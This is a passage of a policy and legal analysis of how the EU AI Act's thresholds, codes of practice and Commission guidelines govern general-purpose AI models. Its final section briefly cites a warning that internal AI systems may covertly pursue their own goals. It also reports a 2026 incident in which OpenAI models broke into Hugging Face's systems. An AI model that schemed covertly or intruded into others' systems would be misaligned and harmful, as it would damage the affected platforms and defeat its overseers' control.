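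Raising the threshold has the most supporters. Erben and colleagues argue that 10^25 captures too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They add that a once-alarming capability may become less so as society adapts and defences improve. The staffing concern is real. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. The chairs of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

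Epoch AI's list suggests that raising the threshold to 10^26 in mid-2025 would have exempted most of the models then above it. The list has compute figures for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of those exceed 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The exempted models would have included two from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25, which may help to explain the French position. The list has no model from a German developer.

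The effect would be smaller now. Epoch AI has projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, roughly as many as it counted above 10^25 in mid-2025. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore return the law to about its mid-2025 coverage, but the number of covered models would soon rise again. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10^26 by the start of 2030. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months.

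The Commission's reasons for changing the threshold also matter legally. Article 51 lets it amend the threshold in response to technological developments, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware, but does not mention the regulator's workload or the burden on European firms. After *Dyson*, the vacuum-cleaner case, the Commission would face less legal risk if it justified a higher threshold by advances in the most capable models rather than by the wishes of the French and German governments.

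Lowering the threshold has fewer advocates. Erben and colleagues explain that as algorithms become more efficient, a lower threshold is needed to cover equally capable models, but they recommend raising it. Lowering it would give a small office many more models to oversee. Pinsent Masons thought a lower threshold would amount to official recognition of DeepSeek's impact, while a higher one would suit the Commission's promise to cut red tape.

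Other proposals would replace or supplement the compute threshold. A Joint Research Centre study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying high-impact capabilities from test results. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so principal components analysis, a statistical method, can reduce many scores to a few underlying measures of ability. The Commission could then compare models on those measures, regardless of how much computation each had used. The chairs of the safety chapter also asked the Commission to explore thresholds based on capabilities.

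Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute can be estimated before training starts, whereas test results come later. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, partly because outsiders can verify it. Heim also co-wrote the more cautious study by Erben and colleagues, who say that the link between pretraining compute and capabilities has weakened. The two positions are compatible if regulators use compute as an early filter and capability tests for the doubtful cases. Article 51 already allows that combination, but the Commission would have to specify the tests.

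Erben and colleagues also suggest ways to avoid repeating the dispute every year or two. The Commission could review the threshold twice a year, or set it as a fraction of the compute used in the largest known training run, for example one-tenth. Epoch AI puts that run at about 5 × 10^26, so the threshold today would be 5 × 10^25. A relative threshold would spare the Commission a new political decision each time, but it would make legal duties depend on a quantity that companies often keep secret and outsiders can only estimate.

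In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) raises the legal objection that the Act uses "systemic risk" less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models can do. If so, a better metric would make the category easier to administer but would not settle which risks justify the extra duties.

### Designating a single model

The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, these alerts should make the AI Office aware of models its own monitoring may have missed.

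The Commission must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII, which are listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. They cover:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used, or indications of it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
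- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must still decide whether to designate the model as a systemic-risk model, but a cheap and popular model could come under the heavier duties largely because of how many firms use it, which no compute threshold would capture. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider DeepSeek for designation, whatever its training compute.

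Designation should be faster than changing the threshold. It is a decision about one model, so it needs no delegated act and faces no objection period. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, but only for new and objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. If a model crosses the threshold and its provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate that model too. The duties then date from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

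Designation and rebuttal let the Commission apply the systemic-risk rules to a capable model below the threshold and exempt a weak one above it, without changing the threshold itself. However, each correction takes staff time, and companies have to predict how officials will weigh seven criteria instead of checking one figure. Elected politicians also have less say, because they can veto a new threshold, which applies to every company, but not a decision about a single company.

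The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, however, the Commission had not publicly confirmed that it had designated any model under Annex XIII.

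## The general-purpose AI code of practice: how it was written and what force it has

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not explain how to do the assessment or who in the company should be responsible for it. The Parliament and the Council left that detail to a code of practice, which also covers the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53.

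### The drafting process

The AI Office organised the drafting and appointed outside experts to lead it. In the summer of 2024, it invited model providers, firms that build on their models, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics to apply to take part by 25 August, according to the European Commission. It also ran a public consultation, which drew almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024. The meeting was online and open only to eligible applicants, according to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

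Participants could join any of four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. Nine of them, including Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, wrote the safety chapter. Participants commented at meetings and in writing, and the chairs decided what to change. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which led to complaints about unequal access.

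The chairs published three drafts before the final text:

| Draft | Published | Comments due | Time to comment | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days | Goals, measures and sub-measures |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, over the holidays | New structure of objectives, commitments and measures, with sample performance indicators |
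| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days | 2 commitments for all providers and 16 for systemic-risk providers |

The first draft drew on the consultation and a workshop with model providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Despite the short deadline, participants sent 354 written comments on the draft.

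National governments and the Parliament could follow the work but had no veto like the one that applies to delegated acts. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists three meetings at which the chairs presented their work, two with national representatives on the AI Board and its steering group and one with a joint working group of two parliamentary committees.

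The drafting fell behind schedule. The chairs had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February and published it about three weeks late. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the European Commission still expected a final text in May. Under *Article 56*, the code had to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the Commission received it on 10 July, almost ten weeks late. By then the process had involved more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, according to the Commission.

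Missing the May deadline had no legal consequence, because the Commission could impose its own rules only if the code was still unfinished on 2 August 2025 or proved inadequate. But the delay left companies little time to prepare, since the duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, 23 days after the final text appeared.

The code also had to be found adequate, meaning that it covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission published a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties applied, as recorded in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The AI Board separately assessed the code and also found it adequate. This added some outside scrutiny, since the Commission's own AI Office had organised the drafting.

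### What the three chapters contain

The transparency chapter includes a standard form for recording the information the Act requires providers to keep about each model. Some of it is for the AI Office and national authorities, and some is for companies that build products on the model.

The copyright chapter has a single commitment, which requires signatories to draw up a policy for complying with EU copyright law, keep it up to date and put it into practice. Under the policy, they must identify and respect "reservations of rights", by which authors and publishers refuse to let others mine their works for data. According to the text published by the European Commission, the measures do not affect compliance with copyright law, so a company could follow the chapter and still lose a copyright case.

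The safety and security chapter is by far the most demanding and applies only to systemic-risk models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The final version has ten commitments, down from 16 in the third draft. The main commitment is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, in which the company defines tiers of risk, explains which risks it will accept and describes what it will do when a model reaches each tier. The company chooses these criteria itself, but it must justify them and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

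Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must then give the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as the signatory provides an interim version without delay.

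The chapter is at its most precise on serious incidents. Article 55 requires providers to report them "without undue delay", and the code turns that phrase into deadlines that depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

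Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. These figures will shape how companies organise their incident teams, but no elected body voted on them.

### From statutory duty to job description: Commitment 8

Commitment 8 shows how much the code can add to a short statutory duty. It is based on Article 55(1) and Recital 114, which mentions "accountability and governance processes" as an example of risk management. Neither provision specifies who in a company should do what. Under Commitment 8, signatories must define clear responsibilities for systemic risk, give enough resources to the people responsible, and promote a healthy risk culture.

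Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities. For each, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement that is presumed sufficient if it suits the risks of the company's models.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Arrangement presumed sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising the company's risk processes | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent body |
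| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to incidents | The executives who run research or product development, with managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Assisting with risk management and checking it | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Informing the board whether the measures are adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, supported by internal audit and, where appropriate, outside auditors |

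An AI company whose head of product is also the only executive monitoring systemic risk could not use the presumption, because she would be checking risks that her own products create. The company could still argue that its arrangement meets the measure in another way. Smaller companies have an easier version of the measure, in which one board member can take on most of the oversight.

This presumption is narrower than the one that comes with a harmonised standard. It covers only compliance with Measure 8.1, so the AI Office could still find that the company had failed to mitigate systemic risks as Article 55 requires.

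The rest of the commitment is less exact. Measure 8.2 lists four kinds of resources: staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 gives examples of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities. The company must describe its allocation of responsibilities in its Framework, so the AI Office can compare the description with actual practice.

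Even this level of detail left questions open. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission's digital department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of the commitment. The study interprets the code much as a court would a statute, from its wording, the surrounding law and its purpose. It finds that Measure 8.1 needs the most clarification, compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a detailed checklist. A company working on this duty may therefore consult the Act, the code and the study, of which only the Act is binding.

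### What signing changes

According to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a provider can show that it meets its duties by following the code, by following a suitable harmonised standard once one exists, or by using "alternative adequate means". Signing the code is therefore voluntary, and the Act applies equally to companies that refuse.

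The main benefit for signatories is a simpler way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code, and that being open about their measures earns them more trust. However, according to Samwald and colleagues, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not shift the burden of proof to the authority.

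A company that does not sign the code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with those in the code. Such companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Jahangir's *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* quotes the MLex journalist Luca Bertuzzi as saying that the code is voluntary but "will set the regulatory benchmark".

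The Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations to those in the Act. This is legally correct, since a company can comply with the Act without appointing a chief risk officer or adopting the two-day reporting deadline. But in practice, the company would have to persuade officials that its own approach is good enough, and those officials will have the code to compare it with.

The code carries no penalties of its own, so a signatory that departs from it faces a fine only if it has broken the Act. The signatory would, however, have to show by other means that it meets the duty in question. The code leaves some room for this by recognising that a company may achieve equal or better safety by a more efficient method, and that such methods may deserve wider use.

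The AI Office also promised signatories a lenient first year. Until 2 August 2026, it would treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Two Commission pages differ slightly on how far this went. One says the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments. The other says it will not consider them to have done so and will not reproach them for violating the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine both signatories and non-signatories. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

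Signing may still reduce a fine, because Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. He also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Commission's plan to question non-signatories more closely gives that complaint some basis, although a regulator would need more information from a company that had not said how it intended to comply.

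### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed, and Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

The list later became shorter. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named 21 signatories to the whole code, plus xAI. Companies can withdraw at any time, but the Commission warns that new signatures can take a while to appear, so the total does not show how many left. The list still included all the large American signatories and the European developers Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Meta was still absent, as were the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and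 DeepSeek.

Most of the best-known Western developers have voluntarily signed the code, but frontier developers still don't all share a common set of commitments. Meta, for instance, has made no commitments under the code. The systemic-risk duties still apply to its Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI estimates is well above the compute threshold, and the AI Office will have to judge Meta's compliance case by case.

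### How the code can change

The AI Office must encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of the code "as appropriate" under Article 56(8), which sets no timetable. The Commission has promised a review at least every two years, which would put the first no later than July 2027 if the period runs from publication. It can update the code sooner in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules.

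In the statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the safety chapter had asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the final code in July 2025. They proposed regular reviews, less thorough than the original drafting, and emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. The Commission accepted the two-year schedule but said only that the AI Office "may propose a streamlined process" for updates.

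An emergency update would also be difficult because companies join the code voluntarily. The Commission will share any new text with the signatories and invite them to sign it, so a company that dislikes a revision can decline. A much stricter revision could lose signatories, which gives the drafters a reason to be cautious.

In early December 2026 the July 2025 text was still in force, and there was no public sign of a revised draft. In its questions and answers, last updated on 20 July 2026, the Commission still said that the AI Office "may" facilitate formal updates.

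However, some of the code's requirements can change without a new text. Signatories must keep their Frameworks "state-of-the-art", and the code defines best practice as the methods that systemic-risk providers accept as best "at any given point in time". If leading companies adopt a better test for dangerous capabilities, the others may have to adopt it too. This makes the code more adaptable than a fixed list of tests, but also gives the regulated companies considerable influence over the standard. They could slow its development by agreeing that existing methods are good enough.

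The AI Office can also influence how signatories interpret the code's safety chapter without asking them to sign again. One of the code's recitals requires them to read the chapter in line with any guidance the Office publishes on the Act.

The signatories discuss such questions with the regulator in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The taskforce meets at least once a year to exchange views on how to apply the commitments, and it may comment on draft guidance. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that members used the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, to discuss web crawling, copyright reservations and how information about a model's use after release could improve risk assessments.

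The taskforce is meant to help companies apply the code consistently and cannot rewrite it. Only signatories are members, though it may gather views from outsiders. The AI Office publishes the list of participants and has committed to registering the meetings. Civil society groups and academics had a regular place in the discussions when the code was drafted but have none in the taskforce, although its discussions may affect how strictly the AI Office interprets the code.

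### The 2026 change to Article 56

The original Act let the Commission strengthen a code after the drafters had finished. The Digital Omnibus on AI removed that power by replacing Article 56(6). The comparison below uses the European Union's 2024 text and the amendment by the European Parliament and Council.

| | Original Article 56(6) | Article 56(6) since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the code | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion |
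| What they publish | Their assessment of whether the code is adequate | The Commission's assessment of whether the code is adequate |
| Further approval | The Commission could approve the code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU | None |
| Role of the committee of member states | It would have voted on the implementing act | None |

The change from "AI Office" to "Commission" makes little difference, because under the Act references to the AI Office count as references to the Commission. The change to the AI Board's role matters more, because its national representatives used to assess a code alongside the AI Office and now give an opinion that the Commission must take seriously but does not have to follow.

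The legislators explained in the preamble to the Omnibus that they wanted the Commission to set uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that they considered formal approval unnecessary for codes with limited legal effect and no presumption of conformity. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

This reasoning is convincing for companies that sign, since a finding of adequacy already gives them the benefits described above, but it is weaker for companies that refuse. The Act never explained what "general validity" meant, and that status might have given the code more weight against non-signatories such as Meta. The argument is also partly circular, because formal approval was the step most likely to have given a code more legal effect. The Commission does not appear to have used the power for the general-purpose code, so the amendment took away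 an option without changing existing practice. It also removed the one stage at which national governments could have voted on the code.

The Commission can still set common rules under Article 56(9) if a code is inadequate, and those rules would bind every provider. This gave companies a reason to cooperate in drafting the original code, because the alternative was rules written by the Commission.

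It is less clear whether the Commission could use this power if an adequate code later fell out of date. Article 56(9) sets a deadline of 2 August 2025 for finishing a code but no date for finding one inadequate, and the Commission must keep monitoring whether a code achieves its objectives. This could mean that the Commission may withdraw its approval later and write binding rules. Recital 117 supports the opposite reading, because it appears to tie both conditions to the time when the Act starts to apply. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, so a company could challenge a late use of the power.

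### The code on AI-generated content

In June 2026, the European Commission published a second code of practice, which covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content under Article 50. One section is for providers of generative AI systems, who must mark their output in a machine-detectable form. The other is for deployers, the organisations that use such systems professionally, and covers labelling deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that an organisation can sign either section or both but cannot pick individual commitments.

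The timing was again tight. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 18 June that the adequacy assessment was still under way. Organisations that wanted to be on the first public list had to sign by 27 July, and the transparency duties began on 2 August. Signatures were conditional on a positive assessment, so organisations could sign before knowing whether the code would help them prove compliance. The Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output.

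About 190 organisations had signed the transparency code for AI-generated content by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. That is about seven times the 26 early signatories of the general-purpose code, but the totals are not directly comparable because few companies train general-purpose models, while any broadcaster, advertiser or software firm that uses generative AI may have labelling duties.

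Those who refuse to sign are in much the same position under both codes, although national authorities will do much of the questioning under the content code. The Commission can also replace an inadequate content code with common rules. The Parliament and the Council kept that fallback in the new Article 50(7) when they removed the power to approve the code by implementing act.

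## Commission guidelines: changing what a rule means in practice

A company needs the general-purpose code only if it provides a general-purpose model, but the AI Act has no clear test for which models qualify. Article 3 describes such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission provided a more usable test in July 2025, in guidelines that neither the Parliament nor the Council voted on.

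### How the Commission makes and revises guidelines

Article 96 requires the Commission to develop guidelines on applying the Act and lets it decide most of the procedure. For the guidelines on general-purpose AI, the AI Office published a working paper on 22 April 2025 and accepted comments from companies, academics, civil society and public authorities until 22 May. It also consulted a pool of experts at the Joint Research Centre. National governments saw a version at the AI Board on 30 June, and the Commission approved the final text on 18 July. The process took 87 days and ended 15 days before the duties began to apply.

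The European Commission usually approves the content of guidelines first and formally adopts them once the translations are ready. The title of its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) therefore includes the word "draft", even though the transparency guidelines it concerns are finished.

Revising the guidelines is just as informal, and member states or the AI Office can ask for it. In the July 2025 text, the European Commission committed to reviewing them as soon as practical experience, new technology, market changes or a court ruling made this necessary, and reserved the right to amend or withdraw them. It encouraged companies, researchers and civil society to respond to future consultations, but did not promise to hold one before each change or to give companies a minimum notice period.

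### How a non-binding text limits the Commission

The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, which limits its discretion under EU case law. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005), members of a heating-pipe cartel challenged fines that the Commission had calculated by a method it published only after the cartel had ended. The Court held that once the Commission publishes rules of conduct and announces that it will apply them, it may breach the principles of equal treatment or legitimate expectations if it departs from them in a particular case without good reason. The companies still lost, because they should have foreseen that the Commission might change its policy on fines.

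A provider whose model falls below a number in the guidelines can therefore object if the Commission fines it as though the model were above that number, but it cannot expect the number to stay the same. The Commission has also kept some discretion by calling its numbers "indicative" and requiring case-by-case assessment, so a provider whose model is close to one of them has less protection than a fixed number would give.

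Guidelines can relax the Act more reliably than they can tighten it. When the Commission reads a duty narrowly, companies benefit at once, because the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and has limited its own enforcement. A company can dispute a broad reading, and the Commission would then have to defend it in court.

Few companies will want to challenge a broad reading of a rule. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), pointed out that the Commission expects companies outside the code to report their compliance measures, but does not specify a legal basis for this when it has not requested the information. A company that refused would begin its dealings with its only regulator by withholding information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways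 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests showed that the Office expected providers to have already checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk.

### The compute level for a general-purpose model

The Act's only numerical hint about which models count as general-purpose is in Recital 98, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters and "a large amount of data" but gives no figure for the data. The AI Office's April 2025 working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope*, combined model size and data into one figure, training compute. The AI Office proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and its training had taken more than 10^22 operations. The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 in the final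 guidelines and changed the list of outputs to written or spoken language and images or video made from text.

The formula 6 × parameters × training tokens shows the size of this change. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10^22 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens, but needs about 17 trillion to reach 10^23. Both versions of the guidelines estimate the compute of real but unnamed models, and some of those models changed sides:

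| Model | Training compute | General-purpose at 10^22? | General-purpose at 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 1 billion parameters | 3 × 10^21 | No | No |
| Language, 1.1 billion parameters | 2 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| Language, 3.8 billion parameters | 7.5 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| Image generation, 1 billion parameters | about 1.1 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| Language, 600 million parameters | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
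| Another language model, 1 billion parameters | 6.5 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |

A company whose model moved from "yes" to "no" no longer has to expect the duties of a general-purpose provider. The image model stays above the threshold by a small margin that depends on a guess about how fast the chips ran. The AI Office first assumed 56% of their peak speed, and the Commission later assumed 50%. At 46%, the model would have fallen below the threshold.

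The Commission explained the increase by a change in its sample. It dropped models that academic groups or research non-profits had trained purely for research, because it thought them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. That is a sensible reason to ignore the two smallest models in the table, but the 3.8-billion-parameter language model stayed in the sample and still falls below the new threshold. It has almost four times the parameter count that Recital 98 mentions, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens. A court that gave weight to the recital might well call it general-purpose.

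The new list of outputs, by contrast, widened the presumption. The working paper did not presume that a speech model was general-purpose, but the final criterion includes speech. The AI Office had also cited a model trained only on code as an example that could escape the presumption. The Commission dropped that example and specified that "text" includes code, so the developer of a coding model will now find it harder to argue that the model is not general-purpose. Models for a narrow purpose, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or forecasting the weather, still do not count as general-purpose, even when trained with 10^24 operations.

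Orrick noticed that the word "presumption" also disappeared from this part of the text. The Commission probably could not create a legal presumption in a non-binding document, whereas the presumption at 10^25 is in the statute.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Many European companies adapt other developers' models instead of training their own. The Act's recitals recognise that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider. The AI Office first proposed fixed compute thresholds. The Commission's final guidelines instead use a relative threshold, under which a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

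The table below applies both versions to a model exactly at 10^23 and to two models whose training compute Epoch AI has estimated.

| Original model | Original compute | April: basic duties above | April: systemic-risk duties above | July: provider above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10^23 | 3 × 10^21 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^21 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
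| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

A company might use 5 × 10^24 operations to adapt the Llama model, enough to occupy 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about 12 days at half their peak speed. The April proposal would have required the company to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but under the July criterion it has no duties as a provider.

The Commission argues for a relative measure because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed amount would treat modifiers of large models more strictly for the same work. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* added that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". The Commission acknowledged that few modifications may currently reach a third, and described the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

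The law firm DLA Piper doubts that compute is a good guide to how much a model has changed. It has seen institutions materially alter an open model's capabilities by fine-tuning it with modest data and far less than a third of the original compute. Such an institution could still become a provider, because the Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The institution would have a strong reply, though, since the Commission assures developers in its FAQ that most fine-tuning will not make them providers.

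The relative measure also left a gap for original models just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company adds 2.2 × 10^24 operations to Qwen-2.5 72B. The total, about 1.01 × 10^25, exceeds the threshold in Article 51, but the company does not count as a provider under the criterion because it used less than a third of the original compute. Alibaba's original model was below the threshold. The same can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. In April, the AI Office had covered this case with a separate rule, reasoning that nobody would otherwise have assessed the modified model's systemic risks. The final text omits that rule.

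### When an updated model counts as a new one

The Commission also changed how it treats developers that keep improving their own models. In April, the AI Office proposed counting a large enough modification by the original developer as a distinct model, with its own documentation and risk assessment. Under the final guidelines, everything a provider develops from the same large pretraining run is one model, however much it changes. The provider must keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously, but it does not have to start both again for each version.

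This matters most for models released before August 2025, because the Commission applies their later compliance deadline of August 2027 throughout each model's lifecycle. A developer could release a model in early 2025, build a far more capable version from the same pretraining run in 2026, and argue that the 2027 deadline covers the new version too.

Some companies that publish open-source models also gained. The working paper treated paid technical support as monetisation, so providers selling it would have lost their exemption from the documentation duties. The final guidelines allow paid support as long as it is optional and the model remains freely usable without it.

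### Guidance on other parts of the Act

The Commission has published guidance at several stages of the Act's introduction, usually close to the date on which companies needed it.

| Subject | Commission's text | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Definition of an AI system | February 2025 | 2 February 2025, for the first duties |
| General-purpose models | Working paper 22 April 2025, final 18 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
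| Transparency | Draft 7 May 2026, final 20 July 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Draft template open for comment until 15 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

The two texts from February 2025 cover which software counts as an AI system and which uses are illegal under the Act. The guidelines on prohibited practices appeared when the Act had eight prohibitions, before the nudification ban was added. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems.

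The transparency guidelines explain what short phrases in Article 50 require. The Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people are "informed" that they are dealing with AI. *AI Act State of Play* (Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's May draft called for a notice in the interface at the first interaction and ruled out relying on the terms and conditions. A chatbot for children might need a fuller explanation, while a coding assistant for programmers might need none. The Commission read the deepfake rule as covering depictions of real people, so a video of talking mice would need no label. But it took a broad view of which text informs the public and must be labelled, including company reports and academic papers.

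Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the final version came less than two weeks before the duties began. It also constrains enforcement less than the general-purpose guidelines do, because national authorities do most of the enforcing under Article 50. *Dansk Rørindustri* concerned an authority departing from its own published rules, and the national authorities did not write these guidelines. Kerr-Shaw and colleagues still expect the Commission's reading to influence those authorities. If one of them disagreed with it, companies could face different rules in different countries until a court settled the matter.

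The template for fundamental rights impact assessments is closer to a binding rule. Under Article 27, certain organisations must examine how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they start using it. The AI Office drafted a form for this with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and invited organisations to test it. Once the form is final, organisations covered by Article 27 will have to use it and notify the authorities of the results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The form has to follow the list in Article 27, but its questions will largely determine what organisations look for. They should have more time to prepare than chatbot providers did, because the duty starts more than ten months after the end of the consultation.

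### Models that stay inside the company

The limits of interpretation are clearest with models that only their developer uses. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned that the most advanced systems will first run inside the companies that build them, and that some may only ever run there. They worried particularly about systems that covertly pursue their own goals while helping to build their successors. Whether the Act covers internal models became a more pressing question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An internal research model played the broadest confirmed part. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies cannot assume that AI they keep in-house is outside the Act's scope.

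The Act's definitions mostly favour the companies. The duties fall on a provider that places a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A company that only uses its own model does not supply it to anyone. The legislators knew how to cover such use, because for AI systems they defined "putting into service" to include supplying a system for one's own use, but they did not extend that term to general-purpose models. They also excluded models used for research, development or prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose model until those models reach the market.

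Recital 97 is the Commission's best argument for counting internal use as placing a model on the market. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption would be pointless if internal use never counted. The recital adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission applied the converse of the exemption in its final guidelines, adding two examples of placing a model on the market that were not in the April list: internal use essential to providing a product or service to others, and internal use that affects the rights of people in the EU.

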